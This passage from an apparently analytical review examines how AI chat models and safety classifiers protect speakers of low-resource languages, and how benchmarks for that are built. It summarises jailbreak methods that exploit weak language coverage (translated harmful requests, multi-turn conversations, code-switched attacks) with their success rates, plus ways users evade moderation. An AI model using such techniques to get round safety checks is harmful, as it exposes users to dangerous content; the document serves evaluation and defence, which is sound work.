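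At least part of the gap in ChatGPT's refusals came from its training. Deng and colleagues trained it further on 50 English examples and their translations into the nine languages, and its average rate of unsafe answers outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. In a related experiment, a larger share of safety examples in the training data made the model safer but less accurate on general tasks.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

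Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili). Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. Only 47 requests were left after the researchers discarded all but the best machine translations.

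They conclude that translation alone has become much less effective, and compare their results with a 2023 rate of 83% for Swahili. Deng and colleagues measured that rate in the other half of their work, where they added instructions designed to defeat the model's refusals. For plain requests in Swahili, the 2023 rate was 7.9%. The new results show low rates for single requests, but not the large improvement the comparison suggests.

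Longer conversations gave very different results. Depending on the model, 53% to 84% of them ended in harmful content in English, 60% to 78% in Afrikaans and 42% to 71% in Swahili. The English rates are high partly because the conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English. In Xhosa and Zulu the rates ranged from 22% to 58%, but the models also produced more nonsense. When speakers of these languages conducted the conversations themselves, the average rate across all five languages rose from 60% to 76%. The lower rates in Xhosa and Zulu are therefore probably due more to poor machine translation than to better protection.

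In such conversations, each message may look harmless by itself, so a guard that checks one message at a time would have little to flag in any language, even one it handles well.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study appeared in May 2026, so its rates are a poor guide to the chat models companies offer now.

### When English is the least safe language

A much larger study from the same month, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), complicates the usual picture. It tested 16 commercial models, mostly the cheaper versions in their families, on the MultiJail requests. The researchers varied the settings that control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every request ten times.

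Across all ten languages, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier work would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration, gave the most unsafe answers in English. Grok's rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed a failure to understand the request, so incomprehension does not explain the gap. In a product built on one of these models, English speakers may depend on the guard more than Bengali speakers do.

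To find out where the failures come from, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for a given language. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of the request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result to a probability.

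After allowing for each language's general difficulty, the researchers found that 44% of the requests they compared were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and 17% to 27% for the other seven languages. Large values of τ were most common for physical crimes, such as theft and offences involving weapons. So a model can be about as safe in Javanese as in English on average and still fail much more often on particular subjects.

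In low-resource languages, a model was also more likely to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another. Testing each request only once would not reveal this inconsistency.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though some of the worst cases were mistranslations. One turned a request about stealing a car into one about warming it up. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, which slightly weakens the 2023 results too.

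### Open models leave more work to the guard

The gap is much larger in open models, which an operator can download and run. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) sent 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench to six models in ten languages, three of them low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu).

| Unsafe answers (%) | English | Range over three low-resource languages |
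|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0–8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.5–6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 15.5–39.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 17.0–47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 33.0–49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 45.0–54.0 |

The two commercial models were about as safe in these languages as in English. All four open models were less safe, including the one with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the answers, and native speakers checked a sample in every language except Swahili.

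Suppose a guard in front of Llama 3.1 8B misses 10% of harmful requests in English and 40% in a low-resource language. If the chat model answers 6% of harmful requests unsafely in English and 50% in the other language, and its failures are independent of the guard's, then 0.6% of harmful English requests would end in an unsafe answer, compared with 20% in the other language. That is about 33 times the English rate, although the guard's miss rate is only four times as high.

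The failures may well be related, because both models are likely to handle the same unfamiliar words poorly. If the chat model answered every request that the guard missed, the figure for the low-resource language would rise to 40%. The risk seems greatest for products that run entirely on a phone or a cheap server, where the guard and the chat model must both be small.

Government AI institutes found smaller gaps in two other open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of acceptable answers in every language compared was within about 10% to 15% of the English result. But the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in Swahili on a single category of harm, so the choice of chat model can change how much Swahili speakers depend on the guard. These rates can't be compared directly with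 those in the table, because this test also included harmless requests and required answers to be relevant.

Human annotators reviewed the answers and disagreed with an automated judge on 15.0% of those in Telugu and 18.9% of those in Japanese. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. A guard that checks answers could make the same mistake, though Vij and colleagues did not test one.

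### Does the model understand the harm but fail to refuse?

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it does not understand the request, or because it understands the request but does not connect it to what it learned about refusing. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second explanation. The study covered open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests and rewrote the requests to fit local culture.

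The researchers looked at the numbers inside each model as it finished reading a request. They averaged these for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result, r(English), is the direction in which harmful content moves the model's internal state, and earlier research had linked this direction to refusal. They calculated r(other) in the same way for each African language and compared the two:

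retained signal = [r(English) · r(other)] ÷ [r(English) · r(English)] × 100%

A value of 100% would mean that harmful requests in another language move the model as far in the English refusal direction as they do in English. A negative value would mean they move it the opposite way. For the directly translated requests, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in the main results were below 10%, and six were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

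This is good evidence that the English signal carries over poorly, but weaker evidence that the models understood the harm. Oppong and colleagues point out that translated and culturally adapted requests moved each model in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.95 or more out of 1. But both sets of requests covered the same subjects in the same language, so this could happen even if the models grasped only the topics. A fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request is more direct evidence of understanding. In Twi and Amharic, however, native speakers found that the models often repeated themselves or produced corrupted text, which suggests that the models understood little.

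The retained signals are also only loosely linked to behaviour. Averaged over the models, the probability of a standard refusal phrase was highest in Hausa, at nearly 4%, although Hausa had some of the weakest retained signals. The probability was only about 0.2% in Swahili. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) takes the opposite view. It tests whether a refusal signal taken from one language also controls refusals in others, which is a more direct test of cause. The two positions may be compatible, because the paper's claim covers languages in which models have had safety training. Oppong and colleagues studied models of a size that has had no such training in African languages, so their results can't show whether safety training fails to transfer or never took place.

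The distinction matters for guards too, because extra safety examples would do little for a guard that can't understand the language. Researchers could apply the same measurement to a guard by comparing the direction that separates safe from unsafe messages in English with the corresponding direction in Hausa.

### Why a chat model's results cannot stand in for a guard's

On MultiJail's requests, the small PolyGuard scored about 21 points lower outside English, while some chat models were at their safest outside English. Guards and chat models have different training and different tasks, so an operator can't infer a guard's recall from a chat model's refusals.

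Research on multilingual safety has concentrated on what chat models write. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026), a review of work published up to June 2025, found that 33 of 42 studies classified only the model's answers. Three classified only the user's messages, as a guard placed before the chat model does, and two classified both.

A study of a commercial chatbot may not test the chat model alone, since the company may run its own classifiers around it. An outsider can't always tell which part of the system produced a refusal. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, states that it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product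 separately.

Atil and colleagues tested small classifiers directly. They trained them to recognise unsafe answers using Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests. The best versions had an F1 of 0.89 on other answers from the same model, but only 0.68 on answers from the other five models. For one of those versions, recall stayed at 0.89 while precision fell to 0.55, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. The languages with the best and worst scores changed from one version to another. For these classifiers, a change of chat model was a separate problem from language, and an operator could miss it by testing only on answers from the model used in training.

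## What is known about classifiers in public use?

Commercial moderation services and large social media platforms also protect speakers of different languages unequally. In external tests, three commercial services did worse in other languages than in English, one of them by nearly 36 points of F1 on one test. Operators publish little about individual languages, and the figures that European law requires from platforms cover wrongful removals better than missed harm. Because operators also rarely disclose the size of their classifiers, the evidence shows unequal protection but not whether small size causes it.

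### Outside tests of three commercial services

A company that doesn't want to run its own classifier can send each message to an online moderation service, which returns scores for several kinds of harm. Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Google's moderation services and Perspective API alongside PolyGuard. For each test, the table shows the F1 score in English and the average F1 score for the other languages.

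| F1 | OpenAI, English | OpenAI, others | Google, English | Google, others | Perspective, English | Perspective, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 87.52 | 74.10 | 90.44 | 83.21 | 97.09 | 81.97 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.43 | 68.08 | 59.64 | 53.89 | 69.40 | 64.19 |
| XSafety | 58.02 | 22.48 | 50.44 | 41.84 | 27.64 | 6.64 |
| MultiJail | 82.59 | 66.94 | 83.14 | 80.85 | 53.79 | 45.37 |

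Performance was better in English in all twelve comparisons. Google's service had the smallest gap on three of the four tests, and outside English it had the best XSafety score of the 11 classifiers in the study. Perspective's very low XSafety scores are weak evidence about language differences, because it looks only for toxic wording and XSafety covers many other harms.

Kumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which requests in XSafety and MultiJail were harmful. OpenAI's moderation service had the widest gap of the three on both tests, even though it is built on GPT-4o too, which might be expected to help it agree with the labels.

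The researchers also measured recall on collections of harmful posts. OpenAI's service caught 41.6% of a Ukrainian collection and 34.0% of a set of Thai tweets, while Google's caught 86.6% and 41.8%. OpenAI's service caught 99.8% of a Portuguese collection but only 54.2% of one English collection and 86.8% of another, so recall depends heavily on the choice of posts and these figures can't simply be used to rank languages. Comparing the services on the same posts is more informative. Google's service caught most of the Ukrainian posts, so OpenAI's low recall there was avoidable. Both services missed more than half of the Thai tweets. Google's higher recall may also have come with more false alarms, which can't be measured on collections of harmful posts.

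The ranking was similar for messages that mix languages. On the set of harmful code-switched requests, F1 was lower than on the English version by less than one point for Google, nearly nine for OpenAI and 21 for Perspective.

The results date from 2025, and the scores for Google and Perspective may no longer hold. OpenAI's scores probably still held in May 2026, when the company listed only one dated version of its moderation model, from September 2024. OpenAI says it built the model on GPT-4o, but its announcement doesn't give the model's size. A wide gap between languages in a service like this could come from a small model, from English-heavy training data or from a threshold that suits English best.

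### What "supported language" means

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports an internal test in 40 languages. The new model beat the previous one in 98% of them, with an average improvement of 42%. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old score), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

These gains are relative, and they are large mostly because the old model scored so low. OpenAI scored both models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which cannot exceed 1. If the new Telugu score was 6.4 times the old one, the old one was at most 0.16. By the same calculation, the old scores were at most 0.18 for Bengali and 0.22 for Marathi. How bad such scores are depends partly on how rare harmful items were in the test, but they left a lot of room for improvement.

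The announcement also lists ten languages, including English, in which the new model beats the old model's English score. All ten have plenty of online text. The list suggests that most of the other 30 languages still scored below the old English score. The announcement doesn't show how far any language now trails English, and it gives no recall or false positive rate for any language. OpenAI states that the new scores more accurately reflect the probability of harm, but scores can be accurate on average and still be too low in Khmer.

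Microsoft describes the language support of its moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, in three ways. A product page, *Azure AI Content Safety*, advertises support for more than 100 languages. In a technical post, Microsoft says it trained the model on more than 100 languages but designed it to support eight: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese and French. Elsewhere, Microsoft says it has specifically trained and tested its models in those eight languages, and that the service "can work" in others.

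Microsoft has tested the service in eight languages, none of them low-resource. A customer who reads only the product page could easily assume that Swahili is among the tested languages. "Support" for 100 languages may mean only that the training data included some text in each. Customers also don't have to specify the language of a message, which is convenient for messages that mix languages but removes a point at which the software could warn them that a language is untested.

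### What European law makes platforms publish

Social media platforms give more detail, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires it. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish indicators of accuracy for their automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Few of these languages are low-resource, and the systems check posts and advertisements rather than messages to a chatbot. But the figures for Maltese, Irish and Estonian allow some comparison with larger languages.

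For the first half of 2025, Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the share of automated actions on users' content that the company later reversed.

| Language | Automated actions later reversed |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
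| Irish | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

Reversal rates don't rise steadily as languages get smaller. Maltese has the highest rate of all 24 languages, but Irish and Estonian are near the bottom, and Italian and Spanish are near the top. Facebook may make fewer mistakes in Irish than in Italian, or its Irish-speaking users may appeal less often. Chance could also affect the rates for the smallest languages, since the table doesn't show how many actions each rate covers.

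Reversal rates also vary by the kind of content. Users won 55% of appeals against the removal of nudity or sexual content, compared with 12% for hateful conduct. A language in which Facebook removes more nudity could therefore have more reversals even if the classifiers worked equally well in every language. Meta's automation also includes tools other than classifiers, such as limits on how fast an account can post and software that finds copies of material Meta has already banned.

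Meta calls the reversal rate only an approximate indicator, because the company restores some posts that broke the rules and never restores some that didn't. During those six months, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of users' content in the EU and received 2.3 million appeals against those removals. If most people don't appeal, most wrongful removals may never be counted.

### Why reversals cannot reveal missed harm

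The reversal figures include only posts that an automated system acted on. A threat in Maltese that no system flagged stays online and doesn't affect the rate. A classifier that flagged only the most obvious insults in Irish could have a very low reversal rate while missing nearly everything else, so a low rate is not evidence of good recall.

The same report contains one figure that comes closer to measuring missed harm. When a user reports a post and Facebook leaves it up, the user can ask for another review. Facebook received 1.9 million such requests about users' content and removed 190,000 pieces as a result. Meta doesn't break this figure down by language, and the figure excludes harmful posts that nobody reported.

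Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which implies that roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. These are worldwide averages, so precision could be much lower in Tamil or Swahili. Precision also doesn't count violating posts that Meta missed.

### Recall figures under the new European templates

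Since the second half of 2025, platforms have had to use a common template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall in every official language. The first reports were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports of eight platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, and X gave them for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. The study describes LinkedIn inconsistently, as covering 22 languages in one place and as reporting by country in another.

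Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. A figure for Ireland mostly describes posts in English, and it could look excellent even if the classifier failed on posts in Irish. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it could not easily find such a failure.

Even the overall figures need care. The first three columns of the table come from the platforms. The last is a calculation from them, using this formula:

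share of items that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The part in square brackets is the number of mistakes, both missed items and false alarms, per rule-breaking item. Dividing the overall error rate by that number gives the share of the platform's measured items that broke the rules.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Items that broke the rules (calculated) |
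|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Accuracy is almost useless for judging these classifiers. When 99% of items are harmless, a system that flags nothing is right 99% of the time. YouTube reports 98.9% accuracy, but by its own figures its systems caught only about three in every 2,000 violations. That share, called recall, is so low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way, especially as it reports 99.96% recall for advertisements.

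The last column suggests that the platforms measured very different things. Three-quarters of all posts on X can't have broken its rules, so X probably measured only posts that its systems or users had already flagged. Its recall of 98.7% would then be much too high, because it would leave out harmful posts that nobody flagged. Facebook's 52% may be closer to the share of all harmful posts that its systems catch, even though it is far lower. Snapchat's three figures cannot describe the same set of decisions, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would require an accuracy of at least 89%.

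Recall by language is now public for Facebook and Instagram. Comparing languages within one platform is safer than comparing platforms. The template doesn't include false positive rates, but readers can calculate them from the other three figures if a platform measured all three on the same items and didn't round them too heavily. For X as a whole, the calculated false positive rate is about 0.6%.

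Outsiders can't use the EU's public database of moderation decisions to fill the gaps, though the eight platforms sent it 630 million records in the second half of 2025. *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that platforms don't have to record the language of the content they acted on. The records also contain only metadata, so researchers can't read the posts to identify the language themselves.

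### What users report in four low-resource languages

Outside Europe, much of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared four low-resource languages that CDT studied over 18 months: Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, a group of indigenous languages in South America. They interviewed users, moderators and company representatives, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

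Many survey respondents reported both kinds of error. About 41% had had content removed or restricted, and roughly three-quarters or more of each language group worried about hate speech on social media in their region. Two-thirds had reported posts they thought broke the rules. Tamil users were the most likely to find that platforms ignored their reports and the most likely to have had content removed or restricted (58%, compared with 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili).

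The survey had no English-speaking comparison group, so it can't measure a protection gap. Some of the removals may have been correct, and human moderators rather than classifiers made some of the decisions. The low figure for Kiswahili could mean that platforms make fewer mistakes in that language or that they moderate less of it, and three-quarters of Kiswahili users were worried about hate speech.

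The interviews help explain how errors arise. Companies often assign moderators from one country to content from a whole region, including dialects they don't speak well. Former moderators of Quechua content described trouble applying rules translated from English into Spanish. Moderators' mistakes could spread to the classifiers, because Meta trains its automated systems on human reviewers' decisions. A classifier of any size would repeat the error if it learned from a Moroccan moderator's misreading of Tunisian posts.

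CDT (2024) reports that automated moderation is weak in these languages partly because the training data is inadequate and unrepresentative, and partly because cultural nuance is poorly understood. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who build tools to detect harmful content in the same four languages. They conclude that social and political factors matter, as well as the shortage of data. Elswah and colleagues found that local researchers had collected dialect data and built tools, but often felt that technology companies ignored them.

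Some users adapt to moderation by changing letters or replacing words with emojis to avoid wrongful removal, which presumably works just as well for people who post abuse. Some Quechua speakers chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that platforms often didn't moderate Quechua. A threat in Quechua would probably stay up for the same reason.

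## How far can the tests be trusted, and what would a fair test look like?

The existing tests can establish large gaps between languages, but they are too rough to measure a gap of a few points or to rank the worst-served languages. Most of their items are translations from English, often by machine, and translation can make a guard model look worse or better than it is. Many tests also have too few items in each language. The collapse of small guards in Burmese is better supported than most results, because Burmese speakers edited the translations in that test.

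### How translation can exaggerate or hide a gap

Translation can make a harmful message harmless. In MultiJail, for example, a request about stealing a car became one about warming it up. A guard is right to pass the translated message, but the test counts that as a miss. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful messages in every language, and one harmful item in ten becomes harmless in translation. If the guard passes all of those, its measured recall on the translated test falls to 81%, a nine-point gap caused by the translation errors rather than by the guard.

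Translation errors are common in low-resource languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 tests. Developers of one of them, LinguaSafe, found errors in 71% of their Bengali translations and 36% of their Malay ones. After a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. Not every error changes whether a message is harmful, but translation software can also tone down harmful text. Developers of another test, SafetyBench, found that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers. Dan and colleagues note that translation systems can also add toxicity. A guard that correctly flags an added insult is then marked as having raised a false alarm.

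The quality of a translated test depends heavily on the translator. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o grade translations of 1,725 English messages by two open models, NLLB and TowerInstruct. In Chinese, GPT-4o rated 23% of NLLB's translations and 9% of TowerInstruct's as bad. In Hindi, which TowerInstruct does not support, it rated 4% of NLLB's and 98% of TowerInstruct's as bad. According to Tasawong and colleagues, SEALS, a Southeast Asian test, was translated with Google Translate without human verification.

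Even an accurately translated test can miss gaps in protection, because translations tend to be in standard, correctly spelled prose, while people who write to chatbots use slang, abbreviations and dialect, and mix languages. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian test, IndoSafety, in which chat models that seemed safe on formal prompts gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. IndoSafety did not test safety classifiers, but they would have to process the same kind of wording.

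Developers also usually copy the English labels onto the translations, which ignores local meanings. In Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, a threat to jump onto the train tracks is a common way to express frustration. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most guards flag it as self-harm. Lists of harms written for English can also leave out harms that matter locally. IndoSafety adds seven Indonesian categories, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy.

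### What human checks have found

Kumar and colleagues checked their translated safety data more carefully than most. They sampled 50 items for each of PolyGuard's 16 languages other than English, and three annotators rated each item. The annotators rated the translations' quality at 81.15 out of 100 on average. They also labelled both the English original and the translation as harmful or safe.

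The researchers measured how well annotators agreed with one another using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kumar and colleagues report an average of 0.46. If annotators call about half the items harmful, two people answering at random would disagree on 50% of them, so an alpha of 0.46 means two annotators disagreed on roughly 27%. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The values listed for individual languages are lower still, averaging about 0.41.

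That average is almost the same for the English originals as for the translations, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the difficulty of judging harm rather than from translation. The disagreement still limits what a score can mean, because a guard can lose points on items that people also dispute.

The labels changed little in translation. Alpha between the majority labels for the original and translated versions averaged 0.94, which corresponds to one or two changed labels among the 50 items. Japanese was the exception, at 0.76, or about six changed labels. But the same annotators rated both versions of each item, which probably made the labels match more often than they would have with separate groups. About half of the items also came from PolyGuard's training data rather than its test data. Kumar and colleagues state that their data do not extend to low-resource languages,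 so the 0.94 is not evidence about translations into Burmese or Hausa.

Abdullahi and colleagues checked UbuntuGuard's translations into low-resource languages mostly by machine. They used a GPT model to find errors in each translated conversation and its set of rules, and to score both out of 100. They kept the pair only if both scores were above 70.

| Language | Average score for the rules | Pairs before filtering | Pairs after filtering |
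|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 95.3 | 345 | 345 |
| Swahili | 93.3 | 435 | 435 |
| Hausa | 66.4 | 468 | 278 |
| Yoruba | 54.3 | 317 | 144 |
| Nyanja | 48.6 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | 42.6 | 388 | 98 |
| Tumbuka | 0.0 | 261 | 0 |

Removing bad translations is better than keeping them, but it changes the test. The remaining pairs in Igbo and Nyanja are the ones the software translated well, and guards may classify those more accurately too. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, disappeared from the results, so an average over the remaining ten languages leaves out speakers who may be among the worst protected.

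The cut-off of 70 is based on little evidence. One native speaker each of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa reviewed 20 pairs, and the researchers applied the same cut-off to the other languages. Even if a reviewer found no faults in 20 randomly chosen pairs, as many as 14% of all pairs could be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level. This matters for Ewe. Its translations scored very well, yet models misjudged 41% of Ewe conversations when the rules were in English. Either the models understand Ewe badly or the automatic score overrates Ewe translations, and nobody can tell which without a check by Ewe speakers.

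### How much chance can change a result

A guard's error rate on a test is an estimate of its error rate on all similar messages. If the test items are a random sample, the 95% interval around the estimate is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the measured error rate and n is the number of items. One example is UbuntuGuard's results when both the rules and the conversations are in the African language. The published error rates combine several models, but they all judged the same conversations, so it is reasonable to treat each rate as coming from one model.

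| Language | Conversations | Measured error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyanja | 39 | 44% | 28% to 60% |
| Luganda | 74 | 42% | 31% to 53% |
| Swahili | 435 | 24% | 20% to 28% |

The Nyanja result is so imprecise that the model could be doing about as well as it does in Swahili, or worse than a coin toss. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test items. Abdullahi and colleagues would have needed about 380 conversations to estimate the Nyanja rate to within five points either way.

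Published confidence intervals can also be wrong. Chua and colleagues report an F1 of 78.89 for WildGuard in Singlish, with a 95% interval from 78.82 to 78.96. For a test of 1,341 items, an ordinary calculation gives a margin of about two points either way. A reader who trusted the printed interval would treat a half-point difference between two guards as real.

Even correct confidence intervals account only for chance variation in which items were sampled. They don't account for mistranslations, doubtful labels or test items unlike the messages people really send. A larger test with the same faults would narrow the intervals without removing the errors those faults cause.

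### Tests that native speakers wrote

Few safety tests avoid these problems by starting from original text in each language. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 tests, 27 of safety and ten of general ability. Eight of the 37 use only native text, while 25 combine native, translated or machine-generated text. Only seven of the safety tests focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the general ability tests. So researchers know how to collect such data but have seldom done it for safety. One reason is the effort required. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions.

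Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built one of the most useful native tests, *SEA-SafeguardBench*, with 50 students from Southeast Asian universities. It has three parts:

- For general topics, annotators edited Google translations of 600 English items into seven languages. They could make the wording ruder or more natural.
- For local topics, native speakers chose subjects such as festivals, foods, taboos and public figures. They then wrote a harmless and a harmful prompt on the same subject, in both English and their own language. This part has 6,020 prompts.
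- For cultural taboos, the researchers listed things that people should not do in each country and generated requests for articles or posts encouraging them. Professional translators put the requests into the local languages, and four annotators judged whether each was harmful.

The second part is especially valuable because its prompts are paired. A guard can't score well by flagging every mention of a religious festival, because half of those mentions are harmless.

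Tasawong and colleagues gave the third part an extra label, "sensitive", for items that might upset some people without being clearly harmful, or on which the annotators had no majority. Criticism of the Thai royal family is one example. Guards can't output that label, so the researchers counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. This choice greatly affects the scores because most of the Tamil and Burmese requests were labelled sensitive.

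Guards did worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English by about the same margin whether the prompts were translated or written by native speakers. On average, the area under the precision–recall curve was 5.7 points lower than in English on translated prompts about general topics and 6.1 points lower on prompts that native speakers wrote. For the small PolyGuard, the gap was about 15 points on both. Annotators had made the translations more natural, however, so guards might still do better on raw machine translations.

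On the taboo requests, the area under the precision-recall curve was about 36 points lower than on general topics, in English as well as in the local languages. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to the guards' poor knowledge of local norms, but part of the drop comes from the smaller share of harmful items. A guard that labels requests at random gets an area equal to that share, which was 58% for general topics but only about 22% for the taboo requests. In the Burmese part, only 16 of 430 requests across both languages were harmful, too few to estimate recall.

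The results for CREST also suggest that unfamiliar subjects matter more than native writing. Both versions of CREST scored much lower on Cultural Kaleidoscope than on translated tests. Bansal and Mishra, who describe Cultural Kaleidoscope as naturally collected, think this shows the limits of machine-translated data. But they ran an English-only guard on the same test, so much of it is probably in English, and translation can't explain a drop on the English items. IndicSafe allows a closer comparison because its items are available in both Indian languages and English translation. CREST scored only about three points lower in the Indian languages.

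### RabakBench, and how a test can reward over-flagging

Chua and colleagues used a different method to build RabakBench, the test they describe in *Lost in Localization*. They started with comments from Singaporean web forums and turned some of them into requests to a chatbot. They also had one language model write new Singlish messages that five existing guards might misclassify, while another suggested improvements. People removed the messages that made no sense.

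Three language models then voted on which of six kinds of harm each message contained. The researchers chose these models by comparing their labels with those of six people on 50 messages. A fourth model translated the Singlish messages into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, so RabakBench has original text only in Singlish. To help the model keep the original tone, professional linguists had chosen or written example translations.

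| F1 on RabakBench | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Flagging every message (calculated) | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

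The scores of WildGuard and Amazon's commercial service fall too far in Tamil for any flaw in the test to explain. The other scores need more careful reading because about 77% of RabakBench's messages are harmful. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than the average of any of the 13 guards in the study. Llama Guard 4 appears to protect Tamil speakers best, but it wrongly flagged 45% of harmless Tamil messages in the Southeast Asian results, and that kind of over-flagging raises scores on RabakBench.

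The adversarial messages also distort the results because Chua and colleagues searched for Singlish wording that guards misjudged. This makes Singlish scores lower than they would be on ordinary messages. The translated versions may not contain the same difficulties, which may partly explain why several guards did better in Chinese than in Singlish.

### Messages that mix languages

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety tests and found that 18 make no allowance for dialect or code-switching (mixing languages within a message). The main exception outside Singapore is Code-Switching Red-Teaming (CSRT), a set of machine-generated attacks that mix several languages in one sentence. In the original study, these attacks were 46.7% more successful against chat models than English attacks, and adding more languages increased the effect.

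Kumar and colleagues and Bansal and Mishra both ran guards on CSRT.

| F1 on CSRT | English version (Kumar) | Mixed languages (Kumar) | Mixed languages (Bansal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, larger version | 94.1 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5B | 94.4 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.7 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| CREST 279M | – | – | 93.2 |
| CREST 560M | – | – | 92.5 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | – | – | 53.1 |

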